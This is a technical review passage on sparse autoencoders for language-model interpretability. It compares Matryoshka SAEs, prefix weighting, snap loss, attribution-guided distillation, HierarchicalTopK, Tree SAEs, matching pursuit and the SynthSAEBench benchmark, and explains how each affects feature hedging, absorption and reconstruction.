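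This also answers a reader who asked, in a comment on the post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, whether random sampling caused the slight mixing of parents and children in the original toy. Computing the loss for every prefix at every step, weighted by its sampling probability, would give the same loss on average and so the same best solution. Sampling adds noise to training, but the mixing would remain without sampling.

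Bussmann and colleagues found little difference in scores between random and fixed prefix lengths when they compared them on SAEs with about 16,000 latents, using three, five and ten prefixes. They drew the random lengths from a truncated Pareto distribution, which produces many short prefixes and few long ones. Random prefixes did slightly worse on SCR and sparse probing. Random lengths can also complicate training across several GPUs, which was another reason to fix them.

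### Equal weights or a multiplier of 0.75

One paper recommends equal weights and the other recommends lower weights for the early prefixes, but they compared equal weights with quite different alternatives. For the standard five prefixes in Bussmann and colleagues' work, the proportional rule gives weights of about 0.06, 0.12, 0.24, 0.47 and 1 when the last is scaled to 1. Each weight is roughly half the next, so the rule is almost the same as a multiplier of 0.5. A multiplier of 0.75 would give the first prefix a weight of 0.32 instead of about 0.06.

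How much this matters depends on where the child latent enters, because only the losses of earlier prefixes penalise absorption. That is one loss if the child enters at the second prefix and four if it enters at the fifth. The table gives the total penalty per token for one unit of unexplained parent, and the angle at which a single parent latent would hedge, using the probabilities from earlier, 0.3 and 0.1.

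| Weighting | First weight ÷ last | Penalty and angle, child enters at second prefix | Penalty and angle, child enters at fifth prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.00, 3.8° | 4.00, 14.0° |
| Multiplier of 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.32, 2.0° | 2.05, 12.1° |
| Proportional | 0.06 | 0.06, 0.6° | 0.88, 8.7° |

In a BatchTopK SAE, absorption frees a place in the quota on every token where the child is present. If a latent from the last prefix takes that place and explains an unrelated feature of strength $s$, it removes $s^2$ of error from the full reconstruction. Absorption then lowers the total loss if $s^2$ exceeds the penalty in the table. For a child in the second prefix, the feature would need to be stronger than the parent under equal weights, but only 56% as strong at a multiplier of 0.75 and 24% as strong under the proportional rule. Many tokens plausibly have an unused feature at a quarter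 of the parent's strength, and few have one at more than half. If so, absorption could stay low at 0.75 and return under the proportional rule, as the two papers found.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of scores. Bussmann and colleagues rejected the proportional weights because of their absorption and SCR results. The absorption rate doesn't detect hedging, so putting more weight on the early prefixes will nearly always score well on it. SCR also improved with higher early weights in *Feature Hedging*, so the papers agree on SCR. The preference for 0.75 comes from scores that Bussmann and colleagues didn't cite when rejecting the proportional weights.

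The first prefix also differed in size, with 2,048 latents in Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs and 128 in the balancing experiment. The narrower prefix should hedge more and gain more from a lower weight, so the best multiplier for a first prefix of 2,048 may be closer to 1. The proportional rule doesn't transfer between sets of prefixes either. For the smaller prefixes, it would give the first one only 1/192 of the last one's weight, equivalent to a multiplier of about 0.27.

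For a Matryoshka SAE with a very small first prefix and an L0 near 40, 0.75 is the better-supported starting point. With a first prefix of thousands of latents, there is reasonable evidence against going down to 0.5, but it comes from short runs, and nobody has published a comparison of 0.75 with equal weights.

### Better reconstruction or better latents

Each benefit of reweighting has some support, but from different experiments. The proportional weights recovered downstream loss but reduced latent quality. A multiplier of 0.75 improved several measures of latent quality, but *Feature Hedging* doesn't report its variance explained or downstream loss. It probably recovers some reconstruction too, by the inequality at the start of this section, because it gives the full dictionary a third of the total weight instead of a fifth. It could regain at most about two points of variance explained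 at an L0 of 40, if the gap is as large with these prefixes as it was in Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso expected further gains from learning a separate coefficient for each latent, but left this to future work. One coefficient per early latent would not solve their second toy model, where three unequal children share a single parent. Their appendix suggests balancing the effect of each later latent on each early one, which would solve it. But a first prefix of 128 latents in a dictionary of 32,768 has about 4.2 million such pairs, and most of them presumably have no parent-child relationship. A practical method would have to identify the important pairs during training, perhaps from how often latents fire together. No published work appears to have learned coefficients for either individual latents or pairs.

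*SynthSAEBench*, a later paper, adjusts the levels more simply by changing the auxiliary loss that revives inactive latents. The usual version trains all of these latents on the error left by the full dictionary. That error is small, and it is the wrong target for a latent in the first prefix, which should reduce the much larger error left by that prefix. The new version computes a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, using only the inactive latents that the prefix adds and the error it leaves. It scales the term down when few latents need reviving. This worked better than the usual version, especially at low L0. It should help early prefixes use all their latents, which matters for hedging because every unused latent makes a narrow prefix narrower.

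*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the training loss of Gemma Scope 2, Google's large public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, as a weighted sum over nested widths. The weights in such a sum can all be equal, so this description doesn't show that the SAEs are balanced in the sense of *Feature Hedging*.

The same idea works for sparsity instead of width. In a toy model from the post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, combining a loss at too low an L0 with one at too high an L0 recovered the true features. This may make it possible to train a correct SAE without knowing the right L0 in advance.

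## Changing the training instead of the weights: snap loss, distillation and nesting by sparsity

Balance coefficients change only how much each prefix counts in the loss and keep the squared error and the nested prefixes. Researchers have also tried replacing the squared error, retraining around a fixed set of latents, nesting by the number of active latents instead of by dictionary width, and letting child latents fire only when their parents do.

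### Snap loss

Hedging pays because squaring gives large errors so much weight. Before they turned to balance coefficients, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso proposed *snap loss*, which starts with the squared error and switches to the plain length of the error partway through training:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\begin{cases}\|x-\hat x\|^2 & \text{before the switch}\\[2pt] \|x-\hat x\| & \text{after the switch}\end{cases}$$

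In a Matryoshka SAE the switch applies to every prefix's error.

The one-latent toy model shows why this could work. A latent tilted by an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$ leaves an error of length $\sin\theta$ when the parent fires alone and $\cos\theta-\sin\theta$ when both features fire, for tilts up to 45°. The average length is

$$P_p\sin\theta+P_{pc}\,(\cos\theta-\sin\theta)$$

A small tilt now raises the loss by about $\theta$ on each parent-only token and lowers it by about $\theta$ on each token with both features, so it reduces the total loss only if the child is present more than half the time the parent is. Under squared error, the increase was about $\theta^2$ and the decrease about $2\theta$, so a small tilt always reduced the total loss.

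The length of the error can have two minima, however. The curve bends downwards between 0° and 45°, so its lowest point is at one end, either the pure parent or the equal mixture. With $P_p=0.35$ and $P_{pc}=0.2$, the curve that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso plotted has a minimum at both ends, and the one at the parent is lower. Training starts with squared error because it has only one minimum, here at about 24°, and from there the new loss slopes down to the parent. By the same formulas, the latent ends exactly at $p$ if the child is present in fewer than 40% of the parent's appearances, and at the equal mixture if it is present in more.

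Snap loss recovered the main feature exactly in the hierarchical, correlated and anti-correlated versions of the one-latent model. It also brought the decoder bias back to zero. In the toy Matryoshka SAE with three parents and nine children, it removed the children from the parent latents and the negative sibling components from the child latents. That supports the earlier suggestion that the negative sibling components Costa and colleagues found came from hedging in the parent.

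The method failed in harder toy models. With 20 correlated features and five latents, it gave much cleaner latents when the features without latents fired about 10% of the time, but no longer prevented hedging at 15%. It also failed when a parent feature had 14 children and never fired without at least one of them. Many real parent features are probably like this, since every punctuation mark or noun is a particular one.

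Language-model SAEs also leave part of nearly every activation unexplained, which should weaken snap loss further. Suppose each token has an unexplained part of length $R$, perpendicular to $p$ and $c$, and let $e$ be the length of the error along $p$ and $c$. The total error has length $\sqrt{R^2+e^2}$. When $R$ is much larger than $e$, this is about $R+e^2/2R$, so minimising it is nearly the same as minimising squared error. For the earlier probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the best tilt is:

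| Unexplained length $R$ | Tilt under the length of the error | Tilt under squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 16.8° |
| 0.3 | 6.5° | 16.8° |
| 1 | 14.6° | 16.8° |
| 3 | 16.6° | 16.8° |

If an activation consisted of ten features of length 1, an SAE that missed 27% of the activation's squared length would have an $R$ of about 1.6. A short prefix misses more of the activation than the full dictionary does, so snap loss should help least on short prefixes, where hedging is worst.

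The switch also changes the balance between prefixes. The gradient of $\|x-\hat x\|$ is the gradient of the squared error divided by $2\|x-\hat x\|$, so prefixes with larger errors get relatively less weight. If the first prefix leaves twice the squared error of the full dictionary, its weight relative to the full dictionary's falls to about 0.71. Even if snap loss had improved a Matryoshka SAE, part of the gain could have come from this reweighting.

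### Snap loss on Gemma

On Gemma-2-2B, changing the loss made no clear difference. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained flat and Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens, at L0 values of 20, 40, 60 and 80, with five random seeds per setting. Some SAEs used squared error throughout, others used the length of the error throughout, and a third group, all Matryoshka, used snap loss. The Matryoshka SAEs beat the flat ones on absorption, TPP and sparse probing, but scores didn't differ clearly between losses. Automated interpretability scores were too noisy to show anything. In other runs with smaller dictionaries, variance explained was the same for every loss.

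The public suite of Gemma SAEs with very small early prefixes (128 and 512 latents) includes standard and snap versions of its Gemma-2-2B SAEs, so the two can be compared across layers. Both have 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40, and both were trained on 750 million tokens. The snap version explained more variance in 21 of the 25 layers, but the median difference was only 0.1 percentage points. The largest difference was 1.7 points, at layer 2. At layer 12, both explained 72.6% of the variance.

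This small advantage is not good evidence of cleaner latents. The standard version minimises the summed squared error of all its prefixes, so it need not have the lowest error at full width. After the switch, snap loss gives relatively more weight to the full dictionary, which has the smallest error. Either this or chance differences in training could explain the advantage. Both layer-12 SAEs also slightly exceed the flat SAE's 72% in the comparison by Bussmann and colleagues, with half as many latents. But the layer-12 SAEs trained for longer, and each project measured variance on its own data, so the comparison doesn't show that nesting no longer worsens reconstruction.

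A results file on Hugging Face gives SAEBench's absorption scores for the layer-12 snap SAE. Across the 26 letters, the absorption rate averages 3.7% and ranges from 0.4% for Z to 12.9% for C, where 358 of 2,766 tokens showed full absorption. The test found no feature splitting for any letter. So absorption is low for most letters in this SAE, as it is in other Matryoshka SAEs. The five-seed experiment is better evidence on whether snap loss contributes anything.

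These figures all describe the full dictionary, so we can infer little from them about the 128- and 512-latent prefixes. Another experiment suggests that hedging is large at those widths. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso grew a flat SAE at layer 12 from 64 to 512 latents, adding 64 at a time. About 40–50% of the change in the existing latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size. The share fell as the SAE grew.

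They concluded from the lack of improvement that hedging in real SAEs is either too large for snap loss to fix or too small to notice. The growing SAE suggests that it is too large in early prefixes. But the unexplained part of each activation could make snap loss ineffective even where hedging is moderate. Anyone could test this on the public SAEs by matching the first 128 latents of the two versions and comparing their decoder directions. Snap loss doesn't appear in the later paper, *Feature Hedging*, which proposes balance coefficients instead.

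### Retraining around a core of useful latents

Two training runs on the same data can learn different latents, and some latents within one dictionary largely duplicate each other. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Martin-Linares and Ling, aims at these problems. The method repeatedly retrains a Matryoshka SAE and keeps the early latents that matter most to the language model's predictions:

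1. Score every latent in the smallest prefix of a trained Matryoshka SAE by its estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the *core*.
3. Start a new SAE, copy the core's encoder directions into it and freeze them. Set everything else at random, including the core's decoder directions.
4. Train the new SAE with the nested loss, using the core in every prefix.
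5. Score the core and the smallest prefix again, choose a new core, and repeat.

For a latent with strength $a_j$ and a decoder direction $d_j$ of length 1, the score on one token is

$$|a_j\,(g\cdot d_j)|$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation. This estimates how much the loss would change if the latent's contribution disappeared. The latent's overall score is a high percentile over many tokens, such as the 99th, so a rarely active latent can still score well if its effect is strong when it fires.

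Martin-Linares and Ling began with SAEBench's Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 65,536 latents, and ran seven cycles. The last two cores shared 197 latents. They froze the encoder directions of those latents in new SAEs, trained these SAEs at six sparsity settings from 20 to 640, and compared them with SAEBench's Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs.

The distilled SAEs matched or beat the ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several scores. The clearest gains were on absorption and on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. Automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values.

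The gain on absorption makes sense. A punctuation latent would normally stop firing on commas by acquiring a negative "comma" component in its encoder direction, and freezing that direction prevents this. In the main version of the method, core latents also don't count towards the BatchTopK quota, so turning one off doesn't free a place for another latent.

That exemption complicates the comparison at equal sparsity. The method reduces the quota for the other latents only by the core's share of the dictionary, which is 0.3%. At a nominal L0 of 20, the other latents still get all 20 places, and any active core latents are extra. Martin-Linares and Ling plotted scores against the measured L0, which includes the core. They also trained SAEs with the core inside the quota, and these followed similar trends, so the extra active latents probably don't account for the main results.

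They found that variance explained rose steadily with core size, and that a core with 90% of the total score did nearly as well on reconstruction as one with all of it. Because this compares distilled SAEs only with one another, it doesn't show that distillation recovers the accuracy that nesting loses, and they don't claim that it does.

The evidence on redundancy is weaker still, because there is no direct measurement of it, such as a comparison of decoder directions within each dictionary. The distilled SAEs do share 197 encoder directions across sparsity levels, but only because the method copied and froze them. In a control whose core was 197 random directions, the SAE gradually stopped using the core, whereas SAEs with the distilled core kept using it. So the distilled directions are useful, but almost any trained directions would probably beat random ones. A core of 197 latents drawn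 at random from an ordinary first prefix would be a better test of the selection step.

Distillation probably doesn't reduce hedging. Freezing the encoder preserves any part of a child feature already mixed into it, and the new decoder direction is trained on the same kind of squared error that caused the tilt before. The score could even favor mixed latents, because the score of a latent that writes parts of two features can include the effects of both.

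Finding the core also requires seven full training runs. Once someone has a good core, each new SAE takes no longer to train than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

### Nesting the number of active latents

A researcher who wants SAEs at several L0 values normally has to train one for each. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single SAE to reconstruct well with any number of active latents up to a limit $K$.

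For each token, the encoder runs once and the method keeps the $K$ strongest latents. It adds their contributions to the reconstruction one at a time, strongest first, and measures the error after each step. If $\hat x_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(x)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|x-\hat x_j\|^2$$

The whole dictionary is available in every term, so there are no narrow prefixes. With equally optimised code, the extra terms made a training step about 1.3% longer than for a flat TopK SAE. Using only every eighth term made no noticeable difference to reconstruction.

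The experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of 65,536 latents and a billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. Balagansky and colleagues trained one HierarchicalTopK SAE with $K=128$ and compared it with separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, and with several JumpReLU SAEs. The single SAE explained at least as much variance as the separately trained ones at each sparsity level.

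The shared SAE restricted to its 32 strongest latents is itself a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32. If it beats a separate TopK SAE trained at that L0, the separate one had not reached its optimum, as with the small flat SAEs that Matryoshka prefixes beat. One possible reason is that training with up to 128 active latents updates more of the dictionary on each token.

The method also made it safer to lower L0 after training. When Balagansky and colleagues reduced the number of active latents in flat SAEs trained at an L0 of 128, many latents fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. The HierarchicalTopK SAE kept more of its latents in use. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32, while flat SAEs trained at 128 scored lower than those trained at 32.

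None of this protects parent features, and the loss may encourage absorption. With separate punctuation and comma latents, the first term leaves an error of 1 on a comma, because a single latent can write only $p$ or $c$. A comma latent that writes $p+c$ leaves no error. A Matryoshka SAE penalises such a latent because some prefixes lack it, but in HierarchicalTopK it is always available and can come first whenever it fires most strongly.

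The effect extends beyond the first term. Suppose a token has ten perpendicular features of length 1, including one parent-child pair. If one latent writes both the parent and the child, the reconstruction includes one more feature at every step from the first latent to the ninth. This lowers the loss of HierarchicalTopK with $K=128$ by $9/128$, or about 0.07, but does not lower the loss of a flat TopK SAE with 128 active latents, which can represent all ten features anyway. Raising the limit on active latents normally reduces the pressure towards absorption, but here the small-$j$ terms preserve some of it.

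Consistent with this argument, the latents of the HierarchicalTopK SAE tended to fire less often than those of flat SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to the pressure to reconstruct well with a single latent. More specific latents would fire less often, but less frequent firing alone doesn't establish absorption. Balagansky and colleagues didn't measure absorption or train a Matryoshka SAE for comparison, and the interpretability score can stay high when a parent latent has gaps.

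Hedging is harder to predict. The terms with few active latents should encourage mixing, as a very low L0 does in toy models. But combining low and high L0 recovered the true features in the toy model at the end of the previous section, so the terms with more active latents may counteract this.

### Letting a child fire only with its parent

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, May 2026) builds the hierarchy into the encoder. It divides the latents into levels and assigns each latent beyond the first level either to a parent in an earlier level or to an imaginary root that is always on. A child latent can fire only if its parent does. The loss is the same sum of squared errors as in an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE, with one term for the first level, one for the first two levels together, and so on.

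If the comma latent's parent is the punctuation latent, the comma latent cannot fully absorb it, because turning the punctuation latent off would turn the comma latent off too. A comma latent assigned to the root or another parent could still absorb punctuation.

Every 3,000 to 10,000 training steps, the method moves child latents that have stopped firing to parents with few children and a high accumulated reconstruction error. Halfway through training, it attaches the remaining inactive latents to the root so that they can fire freely.

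Cao and colleagues tested Tree SAEs at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, 500 million training tokens and L0 values from 32 to 80. They gave the Matryoshka SAEs the same level sizes and nearly the same number of active latents per level. The Tree SAEs reconstructed substantially better than both the Matryoshka and flat TopK SAEs, while their absorption and feature splitting stayed close to the Matryoshka SAEs'. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee low absorption, since a matching-pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one at a time, reconstructed best but had more absorption than the flat TopK SAE.

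Unlike a Matryoshka SAE, a Tree SAE can in principle beat the best flat SAE of the same size. In an ordinary encoder, whether a latent fires depends on one direction and a threshold. A Tree SAE also requires the latent's parent to fire. An ordinary encoder can't always reproduce this condition, so the earlier inequality between nested and flat SAEs doesn't apply. The result is therefore more interesting than a win over an undertrained baseline, although a comparison with BatchTopK would have been stronger.

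The first level still has to reconstruct every activation on its own under squared error, so its latents should hedge as before. Cao and colleagues' test for true parent-child pairs can't detect this. They train a probe for the child concept, then check whether the parent's and child's decoder directions are both among the five in the dictionary closest to the probe's direction. If that direction is $p+c$, its cosine similarity is 0.71 with a pure parent latent and 0.88 with the toy model's hedging latent, so hedging can make a parent look more closely related to its child.

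One of their examples may show a similar distortion. A parent latent for times and dates, which fires on words such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", and another latent for political words always fired with it. Hedging in the encoder could cause these weak activations. So could the tree, because a political latent assigned to the wrong parent can fire only if training makes that parent respond to political words. Cao and colleagues found a similar pair of unrelated latents in a Matryoshka SAE, where the second explanation doesn't apply.

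The tree also leaves more latents inactive than other SAEs do. In a test with four levels, reassigning children brought the inactive share close to zero, whereas 8% of third-level latents were inactive without reassignment. But that test used an auxiliary loss at every level, similar to the per-prefix one in *SynthSAEBench*. The main SAEs used the auxiliary loss only at the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents inactive. Cao and colleagues suggest different settings for Gemma-2-2B but report scores only for GPT-2 small, so whether the reconstruction gain carries over to Gemma-2-2B, where the Matryoshka cost is best documented, is unknown.

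## SynthSAEBench: testing the trade where the true features are known

Researchers can judge latents only indirectly in experiments on language models, and toy models with known features usually have only a few dozen of them. *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, scales up the toy-model approach. A program generates activations from 16,384 known features, and researchers train SAEs on those activations as they would on a language model's. At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best of the five types tested, but three of the others reconstructed the activations more accurately.

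### The synthetic activations

Each activation is the sum of the features present in it:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\,d_i+b$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is the feature's strength (zero when the feature is absent), and $b$ is a constant. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have a similar overlap if it had a billion features.

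Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only if its parent does, siblings never fire together, and stronger parent activation makes the child's activation stronger. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set, including the 5,504 outside the trees.

Firing rates fall with a feature's rank, from a target of 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. The 128 tree roots rank first, followed by the 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features at successive lower levels, and then the features outside the trees. An average sample contains 34 active features, of which about 25 are among the 4,096 most common.

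With these settings, the root ranked 64th should fire on about 5% of samples and each of its four children on about 2%. But the children can't fire without the root or alongside each other, so together they can fire on at most about 5% of samples, not 8%. As a result, nearly every sample that contains this root also contains exactly one of its children, and each child appears in about a quarter of those samples. The same is true of most parents in the benchmark, apart from the most common roots, though the paper doesn't discuss this effect.

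Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five random seeds. They made the SAEs narrower than the feature set because a real language model presumably has more features than any SAE has latents. The Matryoshka SAEs used the BatchTopK rule and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents.

### What the two quality scores detect

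The first score, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j=1}^{4096}\bigl|w_j\cdot d_{\pi(j)}\bigr|$$

Here $w_j$ is a latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and $\pi(j)$ is the feature paired with it.

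The second score measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to its decoder direction. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The score is the F1, $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged over all latents.

Hedging and absorption affect these scores differently. In the comma example, with commas on 4% of tokens and other punctuation marks on 6%, the scores would be:

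| Latent | Cosine with its feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation latent that hedges, with no comma latent | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Punctuation latent that stops firing on commas | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Comma latent that writes both features | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Hedging in a strict hierarchy lowers only MCC, while absorption lowers the parent's F1 and the child's MCC. MCC also evaluates decoder directions, which sparse probing and automated interpretability do not.

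### Better features, worse reconstruction

The benchmark's documentation gives exact scores at two L0 values. All are averages over five seeds.

| SAE type | F1, L0 25 | F1, L0 20 | MCC, L0 25 | MCC, L0 20 | Variance explained, L0 25 | Variance explained, L0 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.793 | 0.746 | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.753 | 79.2% | 78.9% |
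| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.578 | 0.604 | 0.583 | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.446 | 0.444 | 0.693 | 0.675 | 83.5% | 82.7% |

At an L0 of 25, the Matryoshka SAEs had a much higher F1 than the BatchTopK SAEs and a moderately higher MCC. Their squared error was about 6% larger, close to the 7% gap on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. The differences in F1 and squared error are far larger than the variation between seeds. For the Matryoshka SAEs, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.002 for F1 and 0.04 percentage points for variance explained.

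Variance explained was a poor guide to feature recovery. Across the five SAE types at an L0 of 25, its rank correlation was −0.3 with F1 and zero with MCC. Five types are too few for a precise estimate, but the type with the best reconstruction had the worst detectors.

However, the Matryoshka advantage depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, its F1 lead over BatchTopK shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04, and BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC. *SynthSAEBench*'s documentation attributes the better scores of some SAE types at 20 to absorption. A flat SAE that represents a parent feature and its child with one latent needs fewer than 25 active latents for a typical sample. At an L0 of 25, it must still activate 25 latents on average, so some fire when their features are absent, which lowers precision.

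Comparing SAEs at the same L0 exaggerates the Matryoshka lead in detection, because users can choose the best L0 for each type. Across these two settings, the best F1 scores are 0.88 for Matryoshka and 0.82 for JumpReLU. The true difference may be smaller, because when Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the same data for an audit of SAE benchmarks, the flat SAEs' F1 kept rising as L0 fell to 15, while the Matryoshka SAEs' F1 peaked at an L0 between 25 and 30.

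### Accurate detectors with distorted directions

No SAE in the original experiments matched supervised probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic-regression probe on the correct labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes averaged an F1 of 0.974. Each probe is a direction with a threshold, much like one latent's encoder, so having linear encoders doesn't explain the SAEs' lower scores. The comparison favors the probes somewhat, because each probe's threshold was tuned to maximize F1, while a latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero. Tuning the latents' thresholds too might remove some weak false positives.

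A later experiment closed the gap in detection. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes having Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 run repeated rounds of experiments on the benchmark. The resulting Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 of 0.97, but its MCC rose only to 0.84. The SAE's encoder estimates the latents' strengths, then corrects the estimate once using the remaining error. Training starts with more active latents than the target and gradually reduces that number.

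Another of the changes directly affects hedging: latents in a short prefix are now trained on the errors of their own prefix and the full dictionary, but no longer on those of the prefixes in between. In the earlier formula for the tilt of a parent latent, $J/N$ is the fraction of the parent's training losses that omit its child. With four equally weighted prefixes, this fraction is 1/4 for a first-prefix parent if its child enters at the second prefix and 3/4 if the child enters at the last. After the change, it is 1/2 in both cases. Hedging should therefore increase towards the nearest level and decrease towards the most specific features. Chanin reports only the combined gain from all the changes, so the effect of this one on MCC is unclear.

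Perfect detection of the features would not be enough to recover their directions. Chanin also trained a decoder with 4,096 directions, giving it the true feature strengths instead of an encoder's output. Every latent then fired exactly when it should, but the MCC was only about 0.87. Chanin doubted that any SAE of this width could do better without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

Hedging explains part of this limit. The 4,096 most common features include the top three levels of the trees but only 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the fourth level. As a result, 1,696 third-level features have no latents for any of their four children. Since one of the four is nearly always present, the best decoder direction for such a parent includes about a quarter of each child, which lowers its cosine similarity with the parent's true direction to 0.89.

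By itself, this would reduce the average only to about 0.96. The rest may come from parents and children that do have latents. If exactly one child is always present, the decoder can move part of the parent's direction into all four children with almost no change in the reconstruction, so squared error only weakly favors the true division. Incomplete training could also contribute.

The original Matryoshka SAEs' MCC of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees, more than twice the 16.8 degrees between the single latent and its feature in the earlier toy model. An error this large matters for steering, even if it doesn't matter for detection.

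### Matching pursuit: better reconstruction without better features

An ordinary SAE computes all its latents' strengths at once. A matching pursuit SAE, which Costa and colleagues introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, chooses latents one at a time. It starts with the activation as the unexplained remainder, $r_0=x$, and repeats two steps:

$$j_t=\arg\max_j\; w_j\cdot r_t,\qquad r_{t+1}=r_t-(w_{j_t}\cdot r_t)\,w_{j_t}$$

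Each round finds the latent that best matches the remainder, then subtracts that latent's contribution. After $k$ rounds, the reconstruction is the sum of the subtracted contributions. Encoding uses the decoder directions, so there is no separate encoder to train.

Costa and colleagues designed this method for hierarchies in which parents are perpendicular to their children but siblings overlap. "Apple" and "pear", for example, might share much of their direction. An ordinary encoder can confuse such siblings because it compares each latent with the whole activation. Matching pursuit compares each new latent only with what earlier latents left unexplained, and what then remains is perpendicular to the latent just chosen.

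They support this case with several results beyond the synthetic tree, where matching pursuit recovered structure that a Matryoshka SAE distorted. On four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, matching pursuit explained more variance than other SAEs at equal sparsity. Extra steps also never increase its error, so users can raise the number of active latents after training, whereas doing so can make a TopK SAE worse.

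When Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's activations for images and captions, most latents in ordinary SAEs responded to only one of the two, while many matching pursuit latents responded to both. These may be concepts shared by images and text, as the researchers suggest, but a latent that mixed unrelated features could also respond to both. They present matching pursuit as a way to study hierarchical features, not as a generally better SAE, and warn that it may fail on very noisy data.

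*SynthSAEBench* has much more overlap between features, with about 21 features per dimension. The synthetic tree had 20 features in 20 dimensions, with fewer than two active on average. On the benchmark, matching pursuit explained the most variance of any SAE type but had an F1 of only 0.45. About 17% of its latents had the same closest feature as another latent, compared with 0.1% for Matryoshka SAEs.

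To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. With more overlap, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but their F1 and MCC fell, while every other SAE type explained less variance. They conclude that matching pursuit reconstructs the noise from overlapping features with latents that don't match the features present.

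This is plausible because matching pursuit can search the remainder for chance matches after every step, whereas an ordinary encoder encodes the input only once. If the remainder and the decoder's 4,096 directions were all random, the best match would remove about 5% of the remainder's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536.

The variance explained also supports this. About nine of the 34 active features in an average sample are outside the 4,096 most common, so a dictionary of only those most common directions would leave roughly 20–26% of the variance unexplained. Matching pursuit left only 16.5%, so some of its latents were probably reconstructing features they don't match. A more direct test would run matching pursuit with the true directions as its dictionary and count how often it chose features absent from the sample. This would separate faults in choosing latents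 from faults in learning them.

The modified Matryoshka SAE gives further evidence that repeated correction can harm feature recovery. One small correction to the encoder's estimate improved recovery, but several corrections made the latents follow the true features less closely, even though they raised variance explained.

Matching pursuit also makes absorption easier. Suppose the punctuation latent writes $p$ and another latent writes $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. On a comma, the second latent has the larger match, 1.41 against 1, so the algorithm selects it first. Subtracting its contribution leaves nothing for the punctuation latent to reconstruct, so that latent stays off automatically, whereas a flat SAE has to learn an encoder that turns it off.

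Chanin found the predicted pattern on Gemma-2-2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025). At L0 values of 85 and 265, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction and the most absorption, while Matryoshka SAEs had the worst reconstruction and the least absorption. Matching pursuit also did worse at sparse probing. Chanin cautions that the study was not rigorous, and it involved only a few SAEs. Each selection step in matching pursuit takes as much compute as encoding the activation once in an ordinary SAE, so some training runs took about a day, compared with roughly two hours for an ordinary SAE.

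### Dead latents at low L0

Matching pursuit SAEs had no *dead latents*, which never or almost never fire. Matryoshka SAEs had many at an L0 of 15, more than BatchTopK SAEs. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to help much. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the poor results of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 to dead latents, not to a fundamental problem with nesting.

But nesting may also cause some of the dead latents. The published firing rates imply that an average sample contains about eight roots and seven of their children. If a Matryoshka SAE represented each with its own latent, those two levels would use up an L0 of 15, and BatchTopK would seldom keep the activations of more specific latents. A flat SAE can avoid this through absorption.

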